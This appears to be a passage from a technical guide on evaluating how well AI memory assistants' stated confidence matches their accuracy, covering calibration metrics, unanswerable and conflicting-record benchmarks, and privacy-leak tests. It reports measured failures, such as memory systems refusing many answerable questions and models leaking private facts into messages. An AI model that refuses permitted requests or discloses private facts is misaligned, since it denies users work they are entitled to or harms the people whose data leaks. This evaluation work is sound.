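r = (average c on right answers − average c on wrong answers) × √(a(1 − a)) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the confidences. For System B, the difference is 0.09 and s is 0.044, so r = 1. For System A, s is zero and r is undefined.

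Unlike AUROC, r depends on the distances between confidences as well as their order. That gives it one practical use. If a tester rescaled confidence with the best possible straight line, the Brier score on the same data would be

a(1 − a) × (1 − r²)

For a system that is 60% accurate with r = 0.3, that is about 0.218. System A scores 0.24 with no discrimination, so a correlation of 0.3 helps little in predicting which answers are right.

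Correlation doesn't measure the level of confidence, so System B gets a perfect 1 while being 35 points overconfident. Correlation can also mislead when a test mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 100 easy questions and gets 90 right, then states 10% on 100 hard ones and gets 10 right. Over all 200 answers, r is 0.8 and AUROC is 0.90. Within each set, every answer has the same confidence, so AUROC is 0.5. The model's confidence distinguishes the easy set from the hard one, which may be useful, but it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either set.

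Ghosh and colleagues met the same problem when they correlated two confidence signals, hedged wording and a probe of the model's internal state. The correlation was 0.086 over all their data, but it rose to 0.83 after they rescaled each signal separately for each combination of model and dataset. They attribute most of the increase to differences in difficulty between the combinations. A tester should therefore report AUROC and correlation within each type of question as well as overall.

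### Which system is more useful

System A is better for someone who must take the stated confidence as given. That person would correctly expect about 40 errors in 100 answers from its 60% confidence, and could use this estimate to decide whether to use the system or how many staff to hire to check its answers. They would expect fewer than five errors from System B, whose average confidence is 95.4%.

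System B is better for deciding which answers to check, provided someone has graded enough of them to find the cutoff. Suppose a human check costs £1 and always catches an error, and a wrong answer that reaches a customer costs £5. Checking saves money when the chance of error is above 20%. An operator who trusts A's 60% confidence will check everything, at a cost of £100. An operator who trusts B's numbers will check nothing, because B's stated chance of error is never above 10%, and the 40 wrong answers will cost £200. An operator who has learned to check every answer for which B's confidence is below 95% will spend £40.

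So the system that is better when its stated confidence is taken at face value becomes the worse one after a few graded answers. No single measure in the opening table captures this change. A tester therefore needs at least one measure of calibration and one of discrimination.

### How the bins change ECE

Researchers divide confidence scores into bins in different ways. Liu and colleagues use ten bins of equal width. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses fifteen. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers in each, so the bins are narrow where many answers have similar confidence and wide where few do.

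These choices can change the result. If the software puts a confidence of exactly 90% in the bin below instead of the top one, System B's two kinds of answer fall into different bins, and its ECE becomes 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.366 instead of 0.354. A wide bin can also hide a large error. Suppose a model states 81% confidence on half its answers and gets 95% of them right, and states 89% on the other half and gets 75% right. In a single bin from 80 to 90%, average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so ECE is 0. Splitting that bin at 85% would give an ECE of 0.14.

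The number of bins also affected the comparison in the data from Ghosh and colleagues. With ten bins, the ECE of their probe was 0.034, nearly equal to the 0.033 for hedged wording. With fifteen bins, the figures were 0.050 and 0.037 for the same 842 questions and the same confidences.

Narrow bins contain fewer answers, which makes the accuracy measured in each bin noisier. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 80% confidence, exactly eight will be right only about 30% of the time, and the gap between accuracy and 80% will average 9.7 points. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so bins with too many right answers don't cancel out bins with too few. If a perfectly calibrated model's confidences were spread evenly over ten bins, its expected ECE would be about 0.10 on 100 answers and 0.03 on 1,000.

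*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) found that the usual calculation overstates the error within the chosen bins, and by different amounts for different models, so it can distort a comparison even when both models answer the same number of questions. The paper's correction estimates how much of the ECE is due to chance and subtracts it, which helps most with many bins or few answers. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes how software makes this estimate. It draws random accuracies for each bin, centered on the observed accuracy and with the spread expected for a bin of that size, and measures how much this extra noise raises the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The corrected figure can be slightly below zero. According to the review, testers who don't apply the correction will reject well-calibrated models too often.

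The correction doesn't recover errors that cancel out within a bin. Random variation raises ECE and wide bins lower it. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) showed that the result on a finite test can therefore be above or below the true error, and that adding bins doesn't always bring it closer. A tester should choose the bins before seeing the results and report an uncertainty interval with the score. The section on running a test covers sample sizes.

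### When a model uses only a few round numbers

Models' stated confidences mostly cluster at a few values, whereas the usual bins are designed for confidences spread over the scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to give their confidence as an integer from 0 to 100 on three sets of questions. The models used only 15 to 28 different values, and each model's three most common values covered 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, on 42.1% of questions, and was right on 85% of those.

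When a model gives the same one or two confidence values for most questions, most bins are empty or nearly so, and a small change in bin edges can move a large share of the answers into a different bin. ECE also becomes little more than the error at those values. For Gemini, the value 100 alone accounts for about 0.684 × 0.21 = 0.14 of a total ECE of 0.15. A tester can avoid this by dropping the bins and reporting accuracy separately for each value the model often uses, along with the number of answers. "Gemini gives a confidence of 100 on two thirds of questions and is right on 79% of those" is also easier to act on than an ECE of 0.15.

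Round numbers affect AUROC too, because they create ties. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and states 50% confidence on ten of the wrong ones and 100% on the rest. Its AUROC is 0.625, which a model could also get by discriminating weakly across all its answers. Here, though, all ten answers at 50% are wrong, and stated confidence doesn't separate right from wrong among the other 90. The coverage curve shows this pattern, because dropping the ten raises accuracy from 60% to 67% and no higher cutoff raises it further.

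*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found this pattern in small open models. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, but 87% to 97% of answers had confidences at the top of the scale, so the remaining 3% to 13% determined the ranking. The paper recommends checking the distribution of confidences before computing any other measure.

Asking for confidence on a scale of 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100 may help a little. Dai and Wang found that it improved discrimination in all seven models they compared. For GPT-5.2, their measure, which adjusts for task difficulty, rose from 0.92 to 0.95. Their questions were multiple-choice or mathematical, with no store.

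### Confidence on wrong answers

People who use a memory assistant suffer most from errors it makes with high confidence, because they are unlikely to check them. A simple way to measure these is to average the confidence over the W wrong answers:

mean confidence when wrong = (1/W) × Σ cᵢ over wrong answers

The measure is 60% for System A and 90% for System B. It can get worse while calibration improves, so it is easy to misread. Suppose an assistant answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and states 90% confidence in each correct answer. Of its 40 wrong answers, it states 90% confidence in 20 and 50% in the other 20. The developer then improves the store, and the assistant now answers those last 20 questions correctly, with 90% confidence.

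| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Average confidence | 82% | 90% |
| Gap | 22 points | 10 points |
| ECE | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 70% | 90% |
| Wrong answers stated at 90% | 20 | 20 |

Accuracy rose faster than confidence, so the gap shrank. Mean confidence when wrong rose by 20 points because the improvement removed the uncertain errors and left the confident ones. The assistant didn't become more confident in any wrong answer. The last row, the number of confident errors per 100 questions, is the most useful for judging harm, and a tester should always report it beside the average. The fall in AUROC reflects a real loss, however, because a user could previously have caught half of the errors by checking every answer below 90% confidence and would now catch none.

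A well-calibrated system still makes some confident errors. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports that one system made 6 errors in 819 answers given with at least 97% confidence, where a calibrated system could make up to about 25. Errors show poor calibration when they are more common than the stated confidence implies. On the culturally specific questions in *MSQA* (2026), most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time even when they reported more than 90% confidence. The paper singles out one setting of GPT-5.2 as reasonably calibrated, but that setting's ECE was 0.341, almost as bad as System B's.

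### Rescaling confidence on held-out data

Rescaling, or recalibration, needs held-out data, which here means graded answers that the tester will not use in the final test. Software fits a rule to those answers and then applies it unchanged to new answers.

The curve in **Platt scaling** has two adjustable numbers, α and β:

c′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(αz + β)), where z = ln(c / (1 − c))

The software chooses α and β so that c′ fits the held-out grades as closely as possible. With α = 0.5 and β = −1, for example, a stated 90% becomes 52% and a stated 99% becomes 79%. Since z is infinite at 0% and 100%, those values first need a small adjustment, such as from 100% to 99.9%. A simpler version, temperature scaling, fixes β at zero and fits only α.

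**Isotonic regression** requires only that the curve never goes down. Suppose the 100 held-out answers look like this:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Rescaled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 54% |
| 90% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 30 | 27 | 90% | 90% |

Accuracy rises with confidence except between 80% and 90%, where it falls. The method merges those two rows, which together have 27 right answers out of 50, and gives both 54%. If the merged value had been lower than the value in the row above, the method would have merged that row too. ECE drops from 0.27 to 0 on these answers, but it would be higher on new ones because some of the differences between rows are due to luck.

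In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) asked Qwen3-8B how likely it was to answer each question in PopQA, a set of questions about less well-known facts, correctly without retrieval. They then rescaled these confidence scores using isotonic regression fitted on a separate validation set. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.618 to 0.029. The scores were about the model's parametric knowledge, so the result doesn't show how well rescaling works for answers from a store.

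ECE also does not measure whether confidence is higher on correct answers than on wrong ones (discrimination). Without retrieval, the model was right on 22.6% of questions, so replacing every stated confidence with 23% would also have given an ECE near zero.

The rest of the experiment gives indirect evidence that the model could partly distinguish the questions it could answer from memory. For each question, it chose between answering at once and retrieving a document first. A right answer earned 1 point without retrieval and γ points with it, where γ was a random number between 0.1 and 0.65. Average accuracy was 22.6% without retrieval and 57.8% when the model always retrieved. The best rule based only on these averages is to retrieve whenever γ is above 0.39 (0.226 / 0.578), which would earn about 0.26 points per question. The model earned 0.283 without the rescaled confidence in its prompt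 and 0.293 with it, so most of its advantage over this rule did not depend on the rescaling.

Rescaling can't create discrimination because it can't separate two answers that had the same stated confidence. A Platt curve with a positive α always rises, so every pair of answers keeps its order and AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression can tie neighboring confidence levels, as it did with 80% and 90% above, which can raise or lower AUROC slightly. If System A had stated 90% every time, rescaling would change every 90% to 60%, giving an ECE of 0 but leaving AUROC at 0.5. For System B, isotonic regression would change 99% to 100% and 90% to 0%, reducing both its ECE and its Brier score to 0.

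Fitting a separate rule for each type of question preserves the order of confidence scores within each type but can change the order between types. Overall AUROC may therefore rise, because the rules use information about which types are hard.

A rescaling rule is also only as accurate as the grades used to fit it, as Feng and colleagues' results with exact match showed, and it holds only while the system stays the same. Suppose a rule converts an assistant's stated 90% to 80% because retrieval usually finds the right record. If the store then fills with outdated notes and accuracy on answers stated at 90% drops to 50%, the rule will still return 80% until someone grades new answers and refits it.

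## Questions the store cannot answer

The measures so far assume that a grader can mark an answer right or wrong. But for some questions, the store doesn't adequately support any single answer, and the system shouldn't pick one. There are five kinds of these unsupportable questions, and a few changes to the dentist example can illustrate them.

| Kind | Question and store | Confidence in any single answer | Response |
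|---|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | "When is my eye test?" No record mentions one. | Near zero | "I have no record of an eye test." |
| False premise | "How long will Thursday's root canal take?" The record describes a check-up. | Near zero | "My notes list Thursday's visit as a check-up. Has that changed?" |
| Cancelled or replaced | "When is my dentist appointment?" The practice cancelled it and hasn't set a new date. | Near zero for any date | "The practice cancelled it, and I have no new date." |
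| Same topic only | "How much will the check-up cost?" A note names the dental insurer but gives no price. | Low, because any price is a guess | "I have your insurer's name but no price." |
| Unsettled conflict | "Which day is my check-up?" One undated note gives Thursday and another gives Friday. | At most about 50% for either day | "I have notes for both Thursday and Friday. Can you check with the practice?" |

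The confidence column refers to an answer of the type the user wanted, such as a date or a price. A model can be much surer of other facts. For example, it may have no idea what the new date is but be 95% sure that the practice cancelled the old one, because a record shows it. The next section covers how to score a confidence given with a refusal. The responses also assume that the missing fact is private. If it is public, the model may know it from training, and the earlier disagreement about falling back on parametric knowledge applies.

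A reply to a question with a false premise needs careful wording because a personal store is never complete. The assistant can safely say "My notes list a check-up," but not "You aren't having a root canal," since the user may have arranged one without telling it. Thakur and colleagues reject that kind of premise denial.

A replaced record makes a question unsupportable only when nothing usable takes its place. When the practice moved the appointment from Tuesday to Thursday, the question about its date still had an answer. The time a question refers to also matters. *Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) sets this out in a table of record states and question types. The model must not use the September record to answer "When is my appointment?", but it needs both that record and the new one to answer "How did my appointment change?"

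### Writing questions that have no answer

Tests of this kind largely go back to SQuAD 2.0, a reading test from Stanford. In the previous version, every question had an answer in the accompanying paragraph, so a program could do well by choosing the phrase that seemed most related to the question. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs don't answer. Earlier datasets contained some unanswerable questions, but most were easy to spot.

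The team paid crowdworkers to write up to five such questions per paragraph. Each question had to be about things mentioned in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, and then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The paragraph doesn't answer the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", but the name of the Act is a plausible wrong answer.

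The rules block two shortcuts. Without the first rule, a program could detect an unanswerable question by how few words it shares with the paragraph. Without the second, it could detect one by finding nothing of the right type in the paragraph, for example no company name when the answer should be a company. The plausible answers misled both people and programs, accounting for about half of the wrong answers each gave to these questions.

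To see how much the human writers contributed, Rajpurkar and colleagues also made unanswerable questions automatically. One method paired a question with a different paragraph from the same article. Another edited questions by replacing names and numbers with similar ones, and nouns and adjectives with their opposites. They trained and tested three programs on each kind of question, mixed about equally with answerable ones. Programs earned partial credit for answers that shared words with the correct one, and full credit for refusing an unanswerable question. The best program scored 83.0 with mismatched paragraphs, 89.6 with edited questions and 67.6 with human-written ones. On the final SQuAD 2.0 test set, it scored 66.3, people scored 89.5, and a program that refused every question would have scored 48.9.

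Human writers also leave clues that a question is unanswerable. In a sample of 100 questions labeled unanswerable, 9 came from adding or removing a negation, as in "What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced?" If "never" is rare in the answerable questions, a model can learn to refuse whenever it appears. Another 7 were in fact answerable, so refusal is the wrong reference answer for them.

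Each way of making an unsupportable question can give the label away:

| Method | Possible clue |
|---|---|
| Pair the question with the wrong document | The two share few words |
| Edit an answerable question by rule | The edits follow a pattern or read awkwardly |
| Ask a person to write one | Some words, such as "never", are more common than in answerable questions |
| Ask about something newer than the store | The question contains unfamiliar names, such as Minecraft's copper horse armor |
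| Leave out a detail needed to choose between records | The question is vaguer than the answerable ones |
| Delete the supporting record | None, if the tester also asks the same question with the record in place |

Deleting a record may not make a question unanswerable, because another record may still contain the fact. The tester has to check that the remaining records don't support an answer.

A tester can look for clues in the questions by giving them to a model without the store and asking it to predict which ones have answers. Mullick and Tüzün ran a similar check on their original questions and found that the wording could reveal the labels, so they adopted a design that rules out such clues.

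### One question, three stores

In their matched-store test, the model gets each question with three versions of a store that differ in one fact. For the question "What should I expect during my next Brazil Carnival trip?", the trip is going ahead in the first version, the user has cancelled it in the second, and the third has no record of a trip. The model has to pick out the second version, where the store holds an outdated record that the model must not use.

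A model that sees only the question gives each question the same score in all three versions. One version is a positive case and two are negative, so each question's score appears once among the positives and twice among the negatives. The two groups therefore contain the same mix of scores, which makes AUROC exactly 0.50, and any higher result has to come from the store.

The set has 148 questions and therefore 444 items. In 88 of the questions the outdated record is a fact that the user later replaced, in 30 it is a cancelled plan and in 30 an expired event. The models see only a summary of the store, which gives the number of records in each state (active, replaced, cancelled or expired) and the names of the stored attributes, such as "trip_plan", without their values. The default summary also lists which attributes have replaced values, but gives only counts for cancelled and expired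 records. In the Carnival example, the only sign of the cancellation is that the count of cancelled records goes from 0 to 1. Each model uses this summary to estimate the probability that the store holds outdated content on the subject of the question.

Mullick and Tüzün compared five language models with a simple name lookup. The lookup uses a small text encoder to measure how similar the question is to each name on the list of replaced attributes, and its score is the highest similarity. The second column of results comes from a fuller summary that also names cancelled and expired attributes. Two of the models were not run with this summary.

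| | AUROC, default summary | AUROC, all states named |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.84 | not run |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.85 | not run |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Name lookup | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Luna, Sol and Opus beat the lookup with the default summary, but only because they used the counts for cancelled and expired records, where the lookup has no names to compare. On replaced facts alone, the lookup scored 0.92 and these three models scored 0.93 to 0.94, a difference too small to be reliable. The summaries listed only 2.6 replaced attributes on average, so the models had little room to beat the lookup.

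When the researchers padded the list to 60 names, the lookup fell from 0.92 to 0.74. GPT-4.1 mini, Haiku and Opus also fell, while Luna and Sol lost only 0.06 to 0.07. The list for the outdated version was still slightly longer than the others, so a model could have used its length as a clue. In a further control with equal lengths and counts, Sol still led the lookup by 0.09, but Luna's lead held on only one of the two measures.

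All of those summaries came from the test's own answer key. For the next comparison, Mullick and Tüzün used text written by FR-Bank, a working memory system they had released, and a separate set of 661 questions.

| | AUROC, summary from the answer key | AUROC, summary from FR-Bank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Name lookup | 0.75 | 0.59 |

FR-Bank marked 5,968 of its 18,936 entries as out of date, while the reference count was about 102. It also kept an obsolete statement marked as active after 72% of replacements. The 661 questions don't form matched sets, so wording alone would not necessarily score 0.50, and some of what remains in the models' scores may come from the wording.

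The other systems had different gaps. At the interface the researchers tested, Mem0 overwrote old values and kept only the time of the update. An assistant using it could give the dentist appointment's new date but not the original one. Graphiti, which stores memories as a graph of linked facts, built its graph from FR-Bank's records for this test. Of the 34 outdated records it could represent, it marked only 13 as outdated and never extracted 11 into the graph.

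The test covers a judgment made before retrieval, about whether the store holds something outdated on the subject, so none of these figures measures confidence in an answer. The researchers leave to later work whether better judgments lead to better answers. The stores also describe 40 invented users. But the matched design doesn't depend on the summary. A tester could let the model retrieve from each version, answer and state its confidence. Any change in confidence would then come from the store or from random variation between runs.

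### Refusals in conversation benchmarks

Tests of conversational memory also include questions that the store cannot answer, but many evaluations leave them out. LoCoMo, introduced in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee et al., 2024), has 1,986 questions. According to *MemMark* (2026), 446 of these are in an "adversarial" category of unanswerable or misleading questions.

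*Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025) marks a reply to such a question correct if it contains the phrase "no information available". This rule rejects "You never told me that" but accepts "No information available, but probably Tuesday". A judge prompt in *Temporal Order Matters for Agentic Memory* (2026) is more flexible, giving 0 out of 3 for presenting the planted wrong answer as true and 1 for sounding uncertain without clearly rejecting the premise.

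*From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) calls it the standard protocol to drop the adversarial category and keep the other 1,540 questions, and *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) does the same. *SAGE* (2026) leaves the category out because it sets out to test how faithfully a system writes its memories, which is separate from refusal. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) adds that most of the systems it compares don't support such questions. A system that never refuses loses nothing on the remaining questions, because a guess always has a better expected score than a refusal. The Penfield Labs audit also covered only those 1,540 questions, so its error rate doesn't apply to the adversarial ones.

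LongMemEval, another widely used benchmark, tests whether a model refuses unanswerable questions, among other abilities. Its common version, LongMemEval-S, has about 500 questions, each with its own chat history of around 115,000 tokens. This would suit a matched-store test, because a tester could edit one history without affecting other questions. Penfield Labs objects that the benchmark is a weak test of memory because each history fits in a modern model's context window. This matters for refusal because the full history shows whether a fact is missing, while search results alone don't show whether the record is missing or the search failed.

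Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues (2026), in *REMem*, kept all 1,986 LoCoMo questions and counted refusals by three memory systems, including their own. They report precision (the share of refusals that were on unanswerable questions) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions that the system refused). The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of answerable questions each system refused.

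| | Refusals | Precision | Recall | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | 954 | 38.9% | 83.6% | about 38% |
| Mem0 | 90 | 40.0% | 8.1% | about 3.5% |
| REMem | 344 | 73.3% | 56.8% | about 6% |

Graphiti refused more than ten times as often as Mem0, though the share of refusals that were correct was almost the same for both. Graphiti refused most of the unanswerable questions, but also about 580 answerable ones. Mem0 refused only 54 answerable questions, but it answered 410 of the 446 unanswerable ones. Yet Shu and colleagues found that Mem0 had discarded most of the details in the conversations, so it often answered with little information.

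AUROC gives a fairer comparison than precision. If a refusal counts as low confidence that the question has an answer, and any reply as high confidence, AUROC is

(1 + recall − share of answerable questions refused) / 2

This gives about 0.73 for Graphiti, 0.52 for Mem0 and 0.75 for REMem. Mem0 was therefore close to chance at deciding whether to answer or refuse. Graphiti was nearly as good as REMem at separating the two types of question, and REMem's higher precision came mostly from refusing less often.

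The comparison has weaknesses. The team that built the winning system ran it, using the open-source versions of the other two systems. The team also counted any failure to produce an answer as a refusal, so some of Graphiti's 954 refusals may have been software failures. REMem still refuses some questions after retrieving the evidence for them, which accounted for 18 of a sample of 100 of its LoCoMo errors.

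### A claim of 99.55%

*Synthius-Mem* (Gadzhiev and Kislov, 2026) reports a far better result for a memory system from the company Synthius, with only 2 errors on 442 false-premise questions from LoCoMo, a score of 99.55%. The system extracts facts about each person from the conversation and stores them by category. Gadzhiev and Kislov argue that this makes refusal easier because a search for an unrecorded fact returns nothing, whereas a search over raw conversation always returns the closest matches, relevant or not.

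Single-hop questions can be answered from a single stated fact. The company's own comparison shows that a high score on them is easy to get.

| | False-premise questions | Single-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synthius-Mem | 99.55% | 96.73% |
| Running summary of the conversation | 97.7% | 6.9% |
| Last 20 turns only | 96.5% | 10.6% |
| Search over past sessions | 95.9% | 40.4% |
| Whole conversation | 87.8% | 71.8% |

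The system with the summary could answer almost nothing, so it refused almost everything and scored 97.7% on false premises. The model with the whole conversation had the most information and the lowest score. Synthius-Mem's 99.55% is therefore little evidence of good judgment on its own. The number of answerable questions it refused matters more.

Gadzhiev and Kislov give no such count, but their other figures limit how high it could be. The system scored 94.37% over 1,813 questions, so it made about 102 errors. Two were on false-premise questions, which leaves about 100 on the 1,371 answerable ones. If the judge marked every refusal of an answerable question as wrong, the system refused at most about 7% of them, so it can't have reached 99.55% on the false-premise questions by refusing nearly everything, as the summary baseline did.

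That calculation depends on the company's own benchmark score, for which GPT-4.1 mini both wrote and graded the answers. Gadzhiev and Kislov also describe the 1,813 questions as the full dataset, although LoCoMo has 1,986. If the system had also refused the 169 missing questions that are answerable, the limit would rise from 7% to about 17%.

The refusals are most likely to be among questions about small details, which the system deliberately discards. It scored 57.66% on these questions. Suppose a user mentions a restaurant once and later asks for its name, which the system has dropped. A refusal is correct given what is in the store, but the system should have been able to answer because the name was in the conversation. A tester who wants to count over-refusals therefore has to compare answers with the original conversation as well as the store.

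### Conflicts with no single answer

The questions in LoCoMo's adversarial category have a simple correct response, which is to say that the information isn't there. When two records conflict and nothing settles the matter, the store has too much information for that. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, built a benchmark called TANGLE from 541 such conflicts in the memories of 40 invented users. It has three types:

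- **Context** (193 cases). Someone asks for the fastest way to reach Greg about a work update. Greg prefers to talk in person in one work setting and by detailed text in another, and nothing shows which setting he is in now.
- **Changing behavior** (121 cases). A user wants help with a sleep schedule, but the records show the user adopting, abandoning and retrying different routines without settling on one.
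- **Sources** (227 cases). A user asks which documents to gather for an insurance claim. The written policy and a verbal exception disagree, and nobody has verified that the exception is valid.

A conditional answer could still be useful for many of these questions. "In person if he's at the station, by text if he's away" might deserve 90% confidence even though neither half does alone. TANGLE rewards this kind of reply. Two model judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, rate each response from 0 to 4 on five scales: noticing the conflict, explaining it, matching certainty to the evidence, asking for the missing information and staying faithful to the records. The certainty scale doesn't measure statistical calibration, because there is no single outcome to compare a probability with. Human annotators scoring a reference set agreed within one point on 85.8% of ratings, which is a loose standard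 on a scale of 0 to 4.

Even when five models received all the relevant records directly, along with six distracting ones, the best model averaged less than 15 out of 20. The average score across models was highest for context conflicts, at about 15, followed by about 12 for source conflicts and between 10 and 11 for changing behavior.

The models were better at noticing conflicts than at responding to them. In the changing-behavior cases, they scored about 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness to the records, but only 0.65 to 1.03 for matching certainty to the evidence and 0.65 to 0.69 for asking a useful question. A typical failing reply accurately described how the user had switched back and forth, then recommended a fixed routine as if the latest one would last. For a tester, this means that a reply that mentions both records doesn't necessarily express uncertainty.

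Simple rules didn't solve the problem. Counting how many records supported each value produced a tie in 28.0% of the context conflicts and a lead of at most one record in 71.5%. A program that looked for opposing words in the records recognized only 18.1% of the conflicts. Yang and colleagues had more success with a two-step method in which the model first chooses an action, such as asking, verifying or suggesting a reversible trial, and then writes the reply. With this method, certainty matched the evidence better in all three models they tried, though Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about as much elsewhere as it gained.

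A second set of tests began with conversations instead of finished records, so each memory system had to extract the facts itself. Letta kept all of the conflicting information in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-Mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%. When a system keeps the written insurance policy but loses the verbal exception, the answering model sees no conflict, and the question looks answerable.

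Every case in TANGLE contains an unsettled conflict, so a model that hedged even on questions with a clear answer would not lose points for it. The matched design would expose such a model by adding, for each conflict, a second version of the store with one more record that settles it, such as a note that Greg started at the station this morning. A model that uses the evidence should hedge in the first version and commit to an answer in the second.

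## When refusal is the correct response

An assistant can be right to refuse a question either because it lacks the evidence to answer or because it knows the answer but has good reason to withhold it from the person asking.

Suppose the assistant that keeps notes about the dentist appointment can also reply to other people on its user's behalf:

| Question | Confidence in the answer | Confidence that refusing is right |
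|---|---|---|
| The user asks, "When is my eye test?" No record mentions one. | Near zero for any date | 97% |
| A colleague asks, "Why is she away on Thursday afternoon?" | 95% for "the dentist" | 90% |
| The dental practice asks, "Which day does she have down for her check-up?" | 95% for Thursday | 3% |

For the eye test, the assistant has low confidence in its answer and high confidence that it should refuse. The colleague's question is different because the assistant can be almost certain that the user will be at the dentist and also almost certain that it shouldn't say so. If the dental practice asks, refusing would be a mistake, and the assistant should answer from the same record.

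If a tester expects low confidence wherever refusal is right, they would count the 95% in the colleague's case as an error, although it is accurate. Training on such grades might teach the model to understate its confidence about anything sensitive, and the user would then also see low confidence when she asked about her own appointment. For private information, the tester should instead ask the model how likely it is that it should withhold the answer from this person. The outcome is 1 if the assistant should withhold the fact and 0 if it should share it. The tester can then compute ECE, the Brier score and AUROC as they would for confidence in an answer.

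Studies of refusal often cover only cases where the model lacks evidence. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, studies epistemic abstention, its term for a model withholding an answer it has too little support for, and excludes safety refusals. Evidence on disclosure comes mostly from research on privacy.

### Private facts in a memory store

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested whether assistants reveal private facts when writing messages for their users. Their benchmark follows the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which treats a privacy violation as sharing information in a way that breaks the norms of its setting. For example, it can be wrong to tell a landlord something that would be appropriate to tell a doctor.

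The benchmark has 10 invented users, each with about 147 facts in memory and 46 tasks, such as writing to a loan officer to apply for a loan. The model receives all of a user's facts in its prompt and writes the message. A second model then lists the facts that the message states in full.

The team used GPT-5 to decide which facts belong in which message. It played three people with attitudes to privacy ranging from strict to unconcerned, and labeled each fact ten times as each person. The team scored only the facts on which all 30 labels agreed, an average of 6.7 to share and 83.7 to withhold per task. About 56 facts per task were left unscored.

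| | Private facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The leak figures count a fact as leaked if the model revealed it at least once in any task where it should have stayed private, with five attempts per task. The figures therefore rise with the number of tasks and attempts. A fact with a 1% chance of leaking in each of 100 messages has a 63% chance of leaking at least once. With one attempt per task, GPT-5's figure was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40.

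The leaked facts were all in the prompt, so these leaks did not come from uncertainty about them. One message to an emergency room's intake desk mentioned a $3,500 bonus that the user's employer was withholding. The model could rightly have been 99% sure of that amount, so a rule that refuses when confidence is low would not have prevented the leak. The models were better at choosing a relevant subject than at choosing facts within it. Writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 shared 81.7% of the necessary financial facts but also leaked 14.3% of the unnecessary ones.

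Telling GPT-5 to be more careful reduced leaks, but its messages also included fewer of the necessary facts. Letting a Qwen-3 model reason before it wrote reduced leaks with almost no such loss. Training may help more. In *It Takes Two* (2026), the share of private facts that a small Qwen3 model leaked after 48 tasks fell from about 26% before training to less than 5% after it. A model that reveals nothing has a leak rate of zero, so a low leak rate is only good if the model still shares what it should.

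CIMemories doesn't measure models' confidence, so its results don't show whether models can identify when a fact should be withheld, but its labels could support such a test. For each fact and task, a tester would ask the model for the fact and its confidence in it, then for the probability that the message should leave the fact out. Confidence in the fact should be high in every case, while the probability of leaving it out should be high for private facts and low for necessary ones.

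This test would not show whether a stated 60% is right 60% of the time, because the labels cover only clear cases, where a good model should be close to 0% or 100%. The cases where 60% might be the right number are among those the team left unscored. The released data also has problems. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) used a different benchmark for its main experiments, partly because many of the labels in CIMemories are empty and many of the memories make sense only alongside other memories. Some of the empty labels may be the cases that the team left ambiguous on purpose.

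### Three ways to score a refusal

Whatever the reason for a refusal, the tester has to decide how to treat the confidence stated with it. The prompt must first make clear what the number means. Otherwise, the same state of knowledge might produce "I don't know, 5%" if the number is the chance that the model's best guess is right, or "I don't know, 95%" if the number is the model's confidence that it should refuse.

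Suppose a system faces 60 questions that its store can answer and 40 that it can't:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 answerable questions | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| 40 unanswerable questions | 0 | 20 | 20 |

It states 90% confidence in each answer and, having been told to give the probability that its response is right, 80% in each refusal.

A tester who leaves refusals out has 70 answers, of which 45 (64.3%) are right. ECE is 0.90 − 0.643 = 0.257.

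A tester who counts each of the 30 refusals as a wrong answer with 0% confidence keeps all 100 questions. The refusals add no error because their confidence matches their accuracy, so ECE falls to 0.7 × 0.257 = 0.18.

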